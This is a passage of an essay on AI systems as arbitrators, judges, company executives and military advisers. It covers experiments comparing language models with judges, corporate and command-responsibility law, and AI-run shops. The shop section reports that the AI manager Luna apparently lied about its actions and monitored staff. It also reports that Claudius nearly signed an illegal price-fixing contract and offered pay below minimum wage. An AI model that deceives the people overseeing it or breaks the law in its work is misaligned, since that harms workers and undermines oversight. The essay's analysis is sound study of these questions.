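7. The human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the award.

The parties' check is the best feature of this design, because they know the facts better than any arbitrator and each has a strong interest in catching mistakes that hurt its side. But they check only the summary of the case. Only the human arbitrator checks the reasoning before it becomes binding, and Mondaq's *Would You Let AI Arbitrate Your Dispute?* notes that the AAA has published no firm guidance on how deeply the arbitrator must review it. The $2,500 filing fee also has to cover both administration and the arbitrator's pay, which limits how long anyone is likely to spend on the case.

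Based on early testing, the AAA claims that its system saves 20 to 25 percent in time and 35 to 45 percent in cost compared with ordinary documents-only arbitration. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the system had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. Once a dispute has started, a party that expects to gain from delay has little reason to agree to a faster procedure. The slow start may therefore be due more to litigants' tactics than to their distrust of machines.

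In *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) present Arbitrus, a fully automated private arbitrator. They claim that it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to $10,000. They are selling the product, so the claim needs independent testing. If it is even roughly right, human arbitrators account for much of the price, and companies with many small disputes may decide they can do without them.

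Courts can still refuse to enforce an award. According to Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, a Canadian court set aside an arbitral award because the arbitrator had relied too heavily on AI, apparently the first ruling of its kind. A losing party would probably struggle to find out that an arbitrator had relied on AI unless the AI invented a precedent or made some other obvious mistake.

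### Why a litigant might want a person

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in an influential paper, *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), that adjudication is distinctive in how the people affected take part in it. Voters take part in an election by voting and traders take part in a bargain by negotiating, while litigants take part in a court's decision by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments for a ruling in their favour. The judge therefore has a duty to decide on the basis of those arguments, since otherwise the litigants' participation is a sham.

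Fuller's account does not obviously rule out an AI. A language model can respond to every argument in a brief, which tired judges sometimes fail to do, and the AAA's procedure lets the parties correct the record before the award is drafted. Anyone who wants to exclude AI on Fuller's account has to claim that responding to an argument requires understanding it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi makes roughly that claim in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024). He argues that even an AI that accurately predicted how a good judge would rule would be an undesirable judge, because its prediction would come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. A losing litigant could then reply to the reasons in the judgment without addressing what produced the result.

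Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher at New York University, argues that respect for the person before the court requires a hearing, in which the court must attend to her own account of what she did and why before applying a rule to her. A person has a point of view that officials must consider, unlike a dangerous building. If only a being with a point of view can pay this kind of attention, a hearing before a machine lacks this form of respect even if the litigant leaves satisfied. Waldron's argument therefore differs from the survey evidence, in which people rated an AI judge more highly when it held a hearing.

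Both arguments depend on the judge having time to listen. A defendant whose case takes four minutes in a crowded courtroom has little chance to participate and gets little respect from the judge. In that situation, the arguments would support hiring more judges at least as much as they support keeping AI out.

Another argument concerns a judge's power to depart from a rule when following it would be unjust. Legislators write rules for typical cases and cannot foresee every exception. Suppose a law suspends the licence of anyone caught driving at twice the speed limit, and a father does so on an empty road because his daughter has stopped breathing. Many people would want the judge to let him keep his licence. Lawyers call this power equity. It is wider than mercy, because the father can claim that he deserves the exception.

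Judges can also abuse the power, or use it unevenly without meaning to. Mystal (2026) argues in *What Happens When 'Your Honor' Is a Robot?* that American courts already treat people differently according to race and wealth. A defendant with a good lawyer is more likely to have his case presented as exceptional. But Mystal expects AI to reproduce the racism in past rulings. He adds that companies could alter a secret system whenever they disliked its results, and that defendants could not examine its reasoning on appeal. Secrecy is easier to fix than bias because a legislature can require an open system, but opening a system does not remove what it learned from biased rulings.

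The preprint *What is it like to be a Judge* raises an objection based on continuity. A human judge remains the same person through the trial, the appeal and beyond, while a developer may retrain or replace a model before the appeal court hears the case, leaving nothing of what made the original decision. This seems easier to fix than the preprint suggests, because a court could require the developer to keep the exact version that decided the case, and an appeal court could rerun it. Appeals against human judges' rulings also go ahead after those judges have retired or died.

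### Judging the judge by results

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, defended AI judges in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He proposed evaluating an AI by its output, as employers evaluate applicants, and imagined courts promoting it for good work. It might start by translating or summarising, then draft opinions as a law clerk does, and finally decide cases. If expert readers found its opinions at least as persuasive as those of good human judges, he saw no sufficient reason to keep it from being a judge. He thought arbitration was a suitable place to test the idea because the parties can consent.

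Volokh chose persuasiveness because experts often disagree about the correct answer to a hard legal question, so no one can mark an AI's opinions as right or wrong. Appeal courts and law schools already judge opinions by how persuasive they are. But the test is riskier for a language model than for a person. Developers train these models to produce text that people rate highly, so they may become persuasive faster than they become right. A panel of lawyers who saw only the opinion might admire a fluent one that left out an inconvenient piece of evidence, so a fair test would have to give them the case file too.

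Aziz Huq of the University of Chicago argued in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that the case for such a legal right is weak. Critics usually object that machines are inaccurate, biased or unable to explain themselves, but people have the same defects. Where an objection is justified, the remedy may be a better machine. Huq suggested that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision might protect people more than a right to a human one. His argument is strongest in routine cases that depend on a prediction or a calculation. It is less convincing where the decision depends on what a defendant deserves, because it is unclear what it would mean to calibrate a machine for that.

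Court delays strengthen the argument for using AI. Ferrari and colleagues cite a backlog of 40 million cases in India's lower courts, and Mondaq reports over 93,000 matters pending as of March 2026. A wage claim may be worthless to a worker if a human judge takes ten years to reach it. AI assistance has reportedly cut case processing time by more than half in some courts.

But most of these savings are possible with the judge still making the final decision. Software that sorts files and assembles routine passages already shortens the wait. Delay becomes an argument for an AI judge only when the human judge's own work is the main cause of it. That point may come sooner if judges verify AI drafts properly, because checking a long draft against the evidence can take almost as long as writing it. A legislature could respond by letting AI make the first decision in small claims and giving every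 loser an easy appeal to a person. This would work badly if the people with the weakest cases appealed and those with the least money or confidence did not.

### The experiments with judges

Posner, a law professor at Chicago, and his colleague Saran tested language models on problems that other researchers had already given to federal judges. The first experiment in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) used a simulated appeal in a war crimes case that 31 judges had already decided. The materials came from a real case at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025). The defendant appeared either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision was either consistent or inconsistent with precedent. Each participant decided the appeal under one of the four combinations.

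The judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent. OpenAI's GPT-4o responded to precedent but not to sympathy, as had the law students in the same experiment. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting the model to behave more like the judges, but none worked. They concluded that the model was formalist, meaning that it applied legal rules strictly and ignored other features of the case.

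About eight of the 31 judges read each of the four versions, so the result is weak evidence that judges in general ignore precedent. It is better evidence about GPT-4o, because the researchers could run the model many times.

The follow-up study, *Silicon Formalism*, used a problem with a clearer answer. In the case, as Lawtee summarises it in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, a driver gives a friend a lift and the friend is injured in an accident. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and participants, acting as judges in a third state, had to choose which of those two states' laws governed the claim. Some sat in Wyoming, which has a firm rule of applying the law of the place of the accident. Others sat in South Dakota, which uses a flexible standard favouring the state with the most significant relationship to the dispute. The researchers also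 varied which party seemed more sympathetic.

GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in every run. The 61 federal judges who had taken the earlier version of the test did so 52 percent of the time, and guessing between Kansas and Nebraska would average 50 percent. With only 61 judges, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 65 percent, which is still far below GPT-5's score.

The experiment does not show that federal judges get the law wrong half the time. The researchers counted any departure from the law as an error, but acknowledged that a judge applying a flexible standard may be using the discretion it allows. In a real court, a clerk would also usually research a technical question like this and write the judge a memo. But discretion cannot explain the whole gap between the judges and GPT-5, because the judges also made mistakes under the firm rule, which gave them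 no discretion, while GPT-5 made none under either the rule or the standard. The judges followed the law somewhat more often under the rule than under the standard, although the difference was not statistically significant.

*Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), a much larger study, tested the conflict between rules and fairness directly, using six experiments with short fictional cases and about 50,000 decisions. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people tended to balance the rule against the justice of the particular case, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to decide justly.

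Requiring reasons or supplying precedents made little difference to the models. This seems to conflict with GPT-4o's strong response to precedent in the war crimes appeal, perhaps because precedent was the law to be applied there, whereas in the short cases the models already had a rule to follow. Asking a model to consider sympathy for the litigant, or to predict what a judge would do, made it somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than the people. The models' answers also varied much less from one run to the next.

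In Posner and Saran's second study, the newer models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, followed the law without exception, which the researchers interpreted as a trend towards stricter formalism. This rigidity may not be permanent, however, because all of the models in these experiments are older than the best ones available in autumn 2026.

### Why both sides cite the same results

A supporter of AI judges can read these experiments as clear evidence that the human judges did worse. Legislators make the law, judges promise to apply it, and a litigant is entitled to the same ruling whichever judge she gets. On this view, the war crimes result is embarrassing because a sympathetic portrayal of the defendant should not affect whether his conviction stands.

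Posner and Saran drew the opposite lesson from their first experiment. Norton (2025), a bankruptcy judge in Kansas City, quotes their view that the apparent weakness of human judges "is actually a strength", because they can depart from a rule that would produce a bad outcome. They added that GPT-4o decided much as the students did, so anyone who thinks professional judges decide better than students must conclude that they also decide better than the model.

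The argument from the students is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the professionals' decisions were better because professionals made them, which the experiment was supposed to help find out. Judges might learn from experience when a rule should bend, but they might also learn that nobody will reverse them for bending it. The experiment cannot be used to distinguish these possibilities, because it measured whether sympathy influenced the judges' decisions, not whether it made those decisions more just.

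Katz and Zamir's results are more useful, because their cases set the rule against a fair outcome. They suggest that people habitually weigh the rule against fairness, and that the models lacked this habit. They also show that a model's choice between law and justice depends heavily on its instructions. If a court used such a model, whoever wrote the instructions would decide how strict the law should be for thousands of litigants at once. That decision is a large part of a judge's authority, and it could pass to a contractor or the court's IT department.

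When a rule is sound, a model that applies it identically in every case removes the luck of getting a harsh judge. But the model would also repeat the injustice of a bad rule every time, whereas a group of human judges would disagree, and their disagreement would show the legislature that something was wrong.

In an April 2026 lecture, reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner doubted that AI would displace judges. He expected them to rely on it more and more behind the scenes, without always admitting it. He saw three obstacles to replacement. AI cannot reliably explain why it reached a decision. Courts belong to a complicated structure of hierarchies and political pressures that would be hard to reproduce. And AI learns from the "official story" in published opinions, which leaves out much of what influences judges.

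His last obstacle weakens the first, since judges whose opinions hide their motives do not reliably explain themselves either. The remaining difference is that people know roughly what can sway another person and can ask about it, whereas a model may be swayed by things no lawyer would think to look for.

Posner said of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". The remark suggests leaving the easy cases to computers and the close ones to humans, much as D'Amato proposed in 1977 that a higher court review the cases that the computer scored near zero. But someone would have to identify the close cases. The models in Katz and Zamir's experiments gave nearly the same answer every time, even where people were divided, so a court that relied on a model's consistency to find the easy cases could miss many of the hard ones.

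## Company executives: duties the law places on named people

Companies have more freedom than courts to choose who or what makes their decisions. Company law requires a person to hold some offices but not others, and it places duties on whoever holds either kind. A company can let software set prices or order stock without permission, but a board that lets software choose its strategy still has to defend that strategy as its own.

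### Roles that only a person can hold

Delaware's corporate law matters most in the United States because most Fortune 500 companies are incorporated there, according to *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023). The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts the board in charge of managing the company, directly or by supervising others. It requires every director to be a natural person, meaning a human being and not a company. An AI therefore can't be a director or sit on a board committee, since committees consist of directors.

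The British rule is weaker. The *Companies Act 2006* requires every company to have at least one director who is a natural person, but other legal persons, such as companies, can fill the remaining seats. An AI cannot be a director because it is not a legal person, but a company with a seat could vote however its software recommended. Parliament passed a stricter rule in 2015 banning corporate directors, but left it to ministers to bring into force.

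Section 76 of Germany's Stock Corporation Act allows only a natural person with full legal capacity to join the management board of a stock corporation (English text in LawEuro, 2021). The same requirement applies to the directors of a GmbH, the usual form for smaller firms. The management board runs the company from day to day, so this rule covers the chief executive.

Delaware has no such rule for officers, who run the company under the board. The bylaws or a board resolution set out which officers a company has and what they do, and the section on officers does not require a chief executive or finance chief to be human. It does provide for vacancies caused by death or resignation, so its drafters presumably had people in mind. If a board called an AI its chief executive, the law would probably treat the AI as software whose output the board had adopted, and the directors would remain responsible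 for supervising it.

### What directors and officers must be able to show

Directors owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. According to Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, directors must use the care that a reasonably prudent person would use in a similar position, and loyalty includes acting in good faith. Under the business judgment rule, courts generally do not ask whether a decision was wise. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes the rule as deference to directors who act loyally and carefully. Suppose a board closes a plant because an AI system predicted that demand would fall, and demand then rises. The rule protects the directors if they informed themselves properly and had no personal interest in the closure.

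The best-known case of a badly informed board is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). Trans Union's directors approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute oral presentation and without reading the merger agreement. The Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent, even though the price was well above the market price of the shares. A board that reads only an AI's one-page recommendation could also be found grossly negligent, even if the recommendation is excellent, because the court examines how the directors decided. The AI's accuracy helps them only if they had reason to think it was accurate when they decided.

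Directors can also defend themselves by showing that they relied on an expert. Section 141(e) of the Delaware statute fully protects a director who relies in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and committees. It also protects reliance on "any other person" if the director reasonably believes in that person's expert competence and the company selected them with reasonable care. The protection is more than six decades old (Uebler, 2020).

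Software does not fit this wording well, since it is neither an employee nor an "other person". A company could argue that stored AI output is one of its records, but that would let a board protect itself simply by saving the output. It is safer for a qualified person to check the AI's analysis and present it as her own report, though her check may be little more than a formality. If the finance director cannot assess the AI's forecast, the board is relying on her skill at choosing and testing software, which may not be the expertise it hired her for.

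The duty of oversight covers problems that directors fail to notice. In *Caremark* (1996), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings legal problems to their attention. The case involved a health-care company whose staff had allegedly made illegal payments to doctors for referrals. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no food-safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety, and the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's lawsuit to proceed. In 2023 the Court of Chancery held that officers also owe a duty of oversight.

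In its guidance on this duty, Faegre Drinker (2026) advises boards to make sure the reporting system works as intended and to act in good faith on red flags. Committees and officers can do parts of the work, but the board cannot delegate the responsibility. An AI that reads every customer complaint could give a board far better warning than Blue Bell's directors had. It could also produce thousands of alerts that nobody reads, and a shareholder who sues may obtain those alerts.

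The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its quarterly and annual reports. Each must state that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. A listed company that called an AI its chief executive would therefore still need a person to sign. An officer who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. Someone who honestly relies on faulty software does not commit this crime, because it requires knowledge that the report is false.

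Britain's Senior Managers regime covers banks, insurers and most other financial firms. The regulator approves the people in the most senior roles, and each has a written statement of responsibilities. When a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can punish the manager if it shows that he did not take the steps reasonably open to someone in his position. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over the bank's 2018 move to a new computer system, which left many customers unable to use their accounts. Abarca had accepted a supplier's assurance that it was ready without doing enough to check. A manager could make the same mistake with an AI vendor's assurances.

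The table sets out roughly what someone under each duty would need to show.

| Duty | After following AI advice | After rejecting AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding on an informed basis | What the directors read and asked, and what they knew about the system's errors | That they considered the advice and had a reason to depart from it, even if the reason proved wrong |
| Relying on experts, section 141(e) | That a competent person, chosen with care, presented the analysis | Nothing, since the section does not oblige anyone to rely on advice |
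| Oversight | That warnings reached the board and someone checked the monitoring system | That they looked into the warning before dismissing it |
| Certifying accounts | That they reviewed the report and evaluated the controls, including the AI's part in them | That they resolved any irregularity the AI had flagged |
| Senior Managers regime | Reasonable steps to test and supervise the system | Reasonable steps to deal with the risk some other way |

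In principle, the business judgment rule protects a director equally whether she follows the AI's recommendation or rejects it, but rejecting it may be riskier in practice. When a decision loses money, the company's files will contain a warning she ignored if she rejected the AI's advice, or an analysis supporting her if she followed it. Duties meant to make directors think for themselves may therefore encourage them to agree with the AI.

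### AI in the executive's place

The most widely cited test of an AI chief executive is a 2024 simulation, which Hamza Mudassir and three co-authors described in *Harvard Business Review*. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) summarises the study, and The Lowdown (2024) reprinted the full article. The simulation was a simplified model of the American car industry. Its 344 human players were students from Central and South Asian universities and senior executives at a South Asian bank. Each round represented a year and offered more than 500,000 combinations of decisions. Players tried to maximise the company's market value for as long as possible without being dismissed by a virtual board.

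The researchers then gave the game to GPT-4o and compared it with the two best students and two executives. GPT-4o did better on nearly every measure, including market share and profit, but the virtual board dismissed it sooner than the students. After early successes, GPT-4o kept pursuing short-term growth, and its successes ended when a simulated shock hit, such as the collapse in demand during Covid-19. The students held less inventory and avoided rigid contracts. The two executives made the same mistake as GPT-4o, and the board also dismissed them sooner than the students.

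A comparison with four people is weak evidence about executives in general, although choosing the best students made the test harder for the AI. Mudassir founded the company that designed the game and sells related services. The result undermines the common argument that human executives learn from experience to prepare for shocks, since the less experienced players here prepared better. But GPT-4o is now an old model, and the researchers gave it no special training for the task.

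*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) tested AI managers in a small shop with real customers. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety start-up, put a version of Anthropic's Claude model called Claudius in charge of selling snacks and other goods in Anthropic's San Francisco office. At first Claudius lost money and sold tungsten cubes well below cost. For the second phase, the two companies ran Claudius on newer models with better tools, and added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to set targets and approve financial decisions.

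The shop mostly stopped having loss-making weeks, but Cash may not have been the reason. Discounts fell by about 80 percent and giveaways by half, yet Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credit. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer helped more than Cash did. Anthropic noted that Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses, so a company should be wary of using the same model for both an AI and its supervisor.

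Cash and Claudius also nearly agreed to a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 American law forbids, but a member of staff stopped them. Claudius tried to hire a security officer for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A person caught each of these small legal problems, which are the kind the duty of oversight is meant to catch.

Andon Labs has since tried AI managers in ordinary shops. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes how the company gave a Claude-based system called Luna $100,000, a credit card and a three-year lease on a San Francisco boutique, Andon Market. Luna could choose the stock, hire staff and dismiss them. After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna had approved every request for time off, even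 when this left nobody to open the shop. It had also posted an employee's salary in a public Slack channel.

Luna did little better at discipline. It wrote a policy under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days led to a written warning, then lost track of the policy for months. According to Goryachev, one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts without receiving any warning. A human manager might be as lax, but an employee could at least ask him whether the policy still applied before he fired her for breaking it.

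A café in Stockholm run by Mona, a system based on Google's Gemini, has had similarly mixed results. Mona obtained permits, advertised jobs and opened accounts with wholesalers, but by May 2026 the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of a $21,000 budget. Its purchases included 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*), as well as 120 eggs, though the café had no stove (Willison, 2026, *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*). An Andon Labs employee blamed some of the excess on the model's limited memory, which no longer held its earlier orders. By November the café still wasn't profitable. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*).

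The losses alone are weak evidence against AI managers, because new cafés run by people often lose money too and neither shop was compared with a similar one run by people. The systems' mistakes are more informative. They forgot their own orders and policies and tended to agree to requests, and both faults would be worse in a large company, where more people make requests and more depends on past commitments. Better memory might fix the first fault. The second may be harder to remove because, Anthropic suspected, it came from training the models to be helpful.

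### Titles and real authority

Some companies have given an AI a senior title but limited duties. NetDragon, a Chinese games company, announced in 2022 that an AI called Tang Yu would be rotating chief executive of a subsidiary. Dictador, a rum maker, named a humanoid robot chief executive, though people reportedly kept control of hiring and firing. In 2024 Abu Dhabi's International Holding Company appointed an AI to its board as a non-voting observer.

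Kazakhstan's national wealth fund went further in October 2025 by making an AI called SKAI a voting director, according to *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*. Its vote may change nothing if the human directors have a majority and agree. The fund could show that the appointment is more than publicity by publishing how SKAI voted and identifying any decision that its vote changed.

An AI system with no legal seat on a company's board can still have more power than a director. Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said in 2014 that an algorithm called VITAL had joined its board. Legally, VITAL was at most an observer, but the firm reportedly refused to make investments that VITAL did not support, which amounted to a veto.

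By this measure Luna has had more authority than the AI chief executives, although it is only a shop manager. In Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business*, which Luna wrote, it claims to make dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and to ask "the Board" about problems it cannot solve. This is plausible, but a log that outsiders could check would be better evidence than the AI's own account.

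### Shareholder consent and harm to outsiders

Investors, staff and regulators want someone they can question, dismiss or sue. The power to dismiss is a weaker reason for a human executive than it seems, because a majority of a Delaware company's shareholders can usually remove a director without giving any cause, and switching off an AI would be easier still. But the threat of removal does not motivate an AI to be careful, for much the same reason that Sparrow thinks nobody can punish a machine. Deleting a system also does not undo the damage it caused, according to the paper on the car-industry experiment, though the same is true of firing a chief executive.

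Staff have a stronger claim to question someone, because Waldron's argument for a hearing applies to a worker facing dismissal as well as to a defendant. Human colleagues can also use an AI to avoid answering questions themselves. A study by the consultancy BCG, reported in Fortune (2026), found that employees who worked with AI tools presented as colleagues felt able to shift accountability to the tools.

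Lawsuits are also a limited threat to directors. Delaware lets a company's charter exempt directors from damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith. Potter Anderson's *The Omnipresent Specter of the Duty of Good Faith* notes that many companies have adopted such clauses. Insurance often covers much of the remaining liability. If shareholders can agree in advance not to claim damages from careless directors, it's hard to see why they shouldn't be allowed to agree to have software run their company.

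This argument from consent is strong when the owners know what they are accepting. They supply the money, they lose it first if the company fails, and they can usually sell their shares if they dislike how the company is run. If bad management lowers the share price, a bidder can also buy the company and replace its managers, human or AI. Defendants have none of these options and cannot choose a court that uses no AI. Consent therefore supports AI managers more than AI judges, except in arbitration, where the parties choose the procedure.

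Owners can already come close to having an AI manage their company. A Delaware limited liability company, which is more flexible than a corporation, may appoint another company as its manager, and that company could follow an AI's recommendations. The University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2017) published an argument for going further and letting service companies act as the boards of corporations. Britain did not restrict companies from serving as directors before the 2006 Act. A service company could use AI and still have money for claimants to pursue, which partly answers the complaint that nobody can sue a machine.

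Consent has limits even among owners. A woman whose pension fund holds shares in 2,000 companies has not meaningfully agreed to AI management at any of them. A minority shareholder cannot stop a founder who controls most of the votes, and a bidder cannot buy the company from him if he refuses to sell. Shareholders also cannot consent to something they do not know about, so a board that follows an AI while presenting its decisions as human does not have their consent. Competitive pressure may lead companies to delegate decisions to AI before asking shareholders.

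The problem is bigger for outsiders, because limited liability means that shareholders can usually lose only what they invested. If a chemical plant poisons a river and the damage exceeds the company's assets and insurance, the neighbours bear the rest, although they never agreed to let software run the plant. Directors' duties don't fill this gap, since Faegre Drinker notes that they allow Delaware directors to consider the interests of employees and communities but don't require directors to protect them. Even in *Marchand*, the plaintiff was a shareholder seeking to recover the company's losses, and the families of the dead had to rely on other law.

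Employees fall between owners and outsiders because they choose the job but have little say over who manages them. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) records claims that Luna lied about its actions and monitored staff, but the summary was generated by AI and is thin evidence. Andon Labs seems to have recognised the general danger. According to Fortune (2026), it formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay, so they have a human-run company to complain to.

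The rules that most firmly name individuals also protect people outside the boardroom. Certified accounts protect investors who were not shareholders when the company prepared the accounts, and the Senior Managers regime protects banks' customers and the wider financial system. Making the company liable would replace some of this protection if it had enough money or insurance. But a fine on the company falls mainly on its shareholders, and an executive who ignored a danger may keep their bonus.

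This suggests that a legislature should consider who would be hurt as well as which office someone holds. It could let the owners of a small design firm put an AI in charge if they carried insurance against claims, while requiring a named person to answer for safety at a chemical manufacturer. Delaware's natural-person rule does not make this distinction, because it applies to the boards of both companies but not to their chief executives.

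## Military commanders: responsibility for the use of force

Unlike company directors, who rarely go to prison for crimes their staff committed, a military commander can be imprisoned for his troops' crimes even if he never ordered them. International law holds him guilty if he should have stopped his troops and did not. The drafters of that rule had human troops in mind, but AI systems now recommend targets to commanders, and some weapons attack targets that no person has approved.

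### Guilt for other people's crimes

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, sets out command responsibility in article 28. It makes a military commander guilty of a crime that others committed if three things are true:

1. The people who committed it were under his effective command or authority, and he had effective control over them.
2. He knew that they were committing the crime or about to commit it or, in the circumstances at the time, should have known.
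3. He failed to take all the necessary and reasonable measures in his power to prevent or stop the crime, or to report it for investigation and prosecution.

The crime must also result from the commander's failure to control his forces properly. A colonel who learns that one of his platoons shot prisoners, and does nothing, will find it hard to plead ignorance if the platoon does it again.

Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) traces the modern doctrine of command responsibility to the 1945 trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whose troops had committed atrocities in the Philippines. Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers military commanders who "should have known" of such crimes. This is a low standard for so grave a charge, since it lets a court convict a commander for carelessness. Civilian superiors, such as a minister or the head of a weapons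 company, must have known of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

The United States, Russia, China and Israel have not joined the International Criminal Court. Their commanders are still subject to their own military law and to customary international law, the unwritten rules that states follow and accept as binding.

### Why an AI system is not a subordinate

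Command responsibility applies only when a subordinate commits a crime, and a weapon cannot commit one. Article 30 of the Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge, which a machine does not have in the legal sense. If an autonomous drone bombs a clinic and nobody intended or foresaw it, there is no crime that the commander failed to prevent or punish. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, reports that nearly all scholars accept this, whether or not they support such weapons. He names Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), who wrote about autonomous cyber weapons, as the exceptions.

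*Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy, first concludes that command responsibility fails for autonomous weapons and later recommends it as a key mechanism. Both claims can be true if the subordinate is the human operator. The usual rules of command responsibility apply to the commander if the operator deliberately sends a drone against a clinic, but article 28 of the Rome Statute does not make the commander responsible if an unforeseen error sends the drone there.

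A prosecutor has other options, the simplest of which is to charge the commander with ordering the crime under article 25. A commander who orders an attack on a village market is guilty whether a rifleman or an autonomous drone carries it out.

Recklessness, which means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway, is a harder case. Customary law sometimes accepts it as enough for a war crime, but Article 30 of the Rome Statute requires that the accused mean to cause the harm or know that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". A commander who launches one strike with a system that he knows picks the wrong person one time in ten has been reckless, but he does not know that this strike will go wrong. After a thousand such strikes, he can be practically certain that some hit the wrong person. A prosecutor could argue that this certainty satisfies Article 30. The defence would reply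 that every army that fires thousands of shells also knows that some will go astray.

An honest mistake is usually a defence to a war crimes charge. A soldier who destroys a Red Cross ambulance because he believes it is an enemy tank has committed no war crime, and Heller adds that this holds even if he was grossly negligent in believing this. A commander who approves a mistaken AI recommendation in good faith has the same defence.

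Heller suggests that a conviction may be easier when many people are involved, because only one of them needs the guilty knowledge. In his example, an autonomous weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it did not know of the flaw, but the programmer who tested it did, so a court could convict the programmer of aiding the crime. Such a conviction would be difficult at the International Criminal Court, because its statute requires an accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A programmer who hid a defect to meet a deadline had no such purpose. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) proposes adapting both accomplice liability and command responsibility to AI.

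A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty, and the Rome Statute expressly leaves that responsibility intact. In *War torts*, Crootof discusses events such as an autonomous weapon sinking a cruise ship, which looks like a war crime although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. She proposes making states liable for such events, much as a private wrongdoer is liable to the person he injured. But victims may struggle to bring a claim in practice because, according to the Lieber Institute article, states are often immune from lawsuits and the evidence about how the system works may be classified.

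### Advice on targets and weapons that choose them

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention. Its operator may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026). Such weapons need not use AI; a naval mine that explodes when a ship passes is an old and simple example. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if its operator chooses the target and fires.

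Unlike an autonomous weapon, a decision-support system only recommends a target, and a person decides whether to attack. The legal difference is large because an office-holder approved the strike, but the technical difference can be small. Bo observes in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that both kinds of system match sensor data to a stored target profile in much the same way. An army could turn a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon by removing the approval step. Some existing weapons fall between the two. The Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2 circle over an area and can attack when they detect something that meets preset conditions.

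The table follows a recommended target through an advisory system. Armies differ in the details.

| Stage | What happens | What may run short |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Drones, intercepted calls and informants supply data | Data on civilians, whom nobody was trying to track |
| Profile | People choose the patterns that mark a fighter, such as often changing phone numbers | Evidence that civilians do not show the same pattern |
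| Nomination | The system matches people or buildings to the profile and ranks them | Reasons for a high rank |
| Analyst's check | A person confirms or rejects the match | Time for each target |
| Estimate of harm | Staff estimate how many civilians are nearby | Recent information about who is in the building |
| Approval | The commander weighs the expected harm against the military gain and decides | Knowledge of the choices made at every earlier stage |
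| Attack | The weapon travels to the target | Time to cancel if civilians arrive |

The profile used to identify fighters deserves more attention than it gets. Someone has decided what counts as evidence of being a fighter before a name reaches the commander, and he may never have seen that decision. He can ask whether the analyst confirmed the match, but he is less likely to ask whether the profile also fits other people, such as aid workers and smugglers who change their phone numbers.

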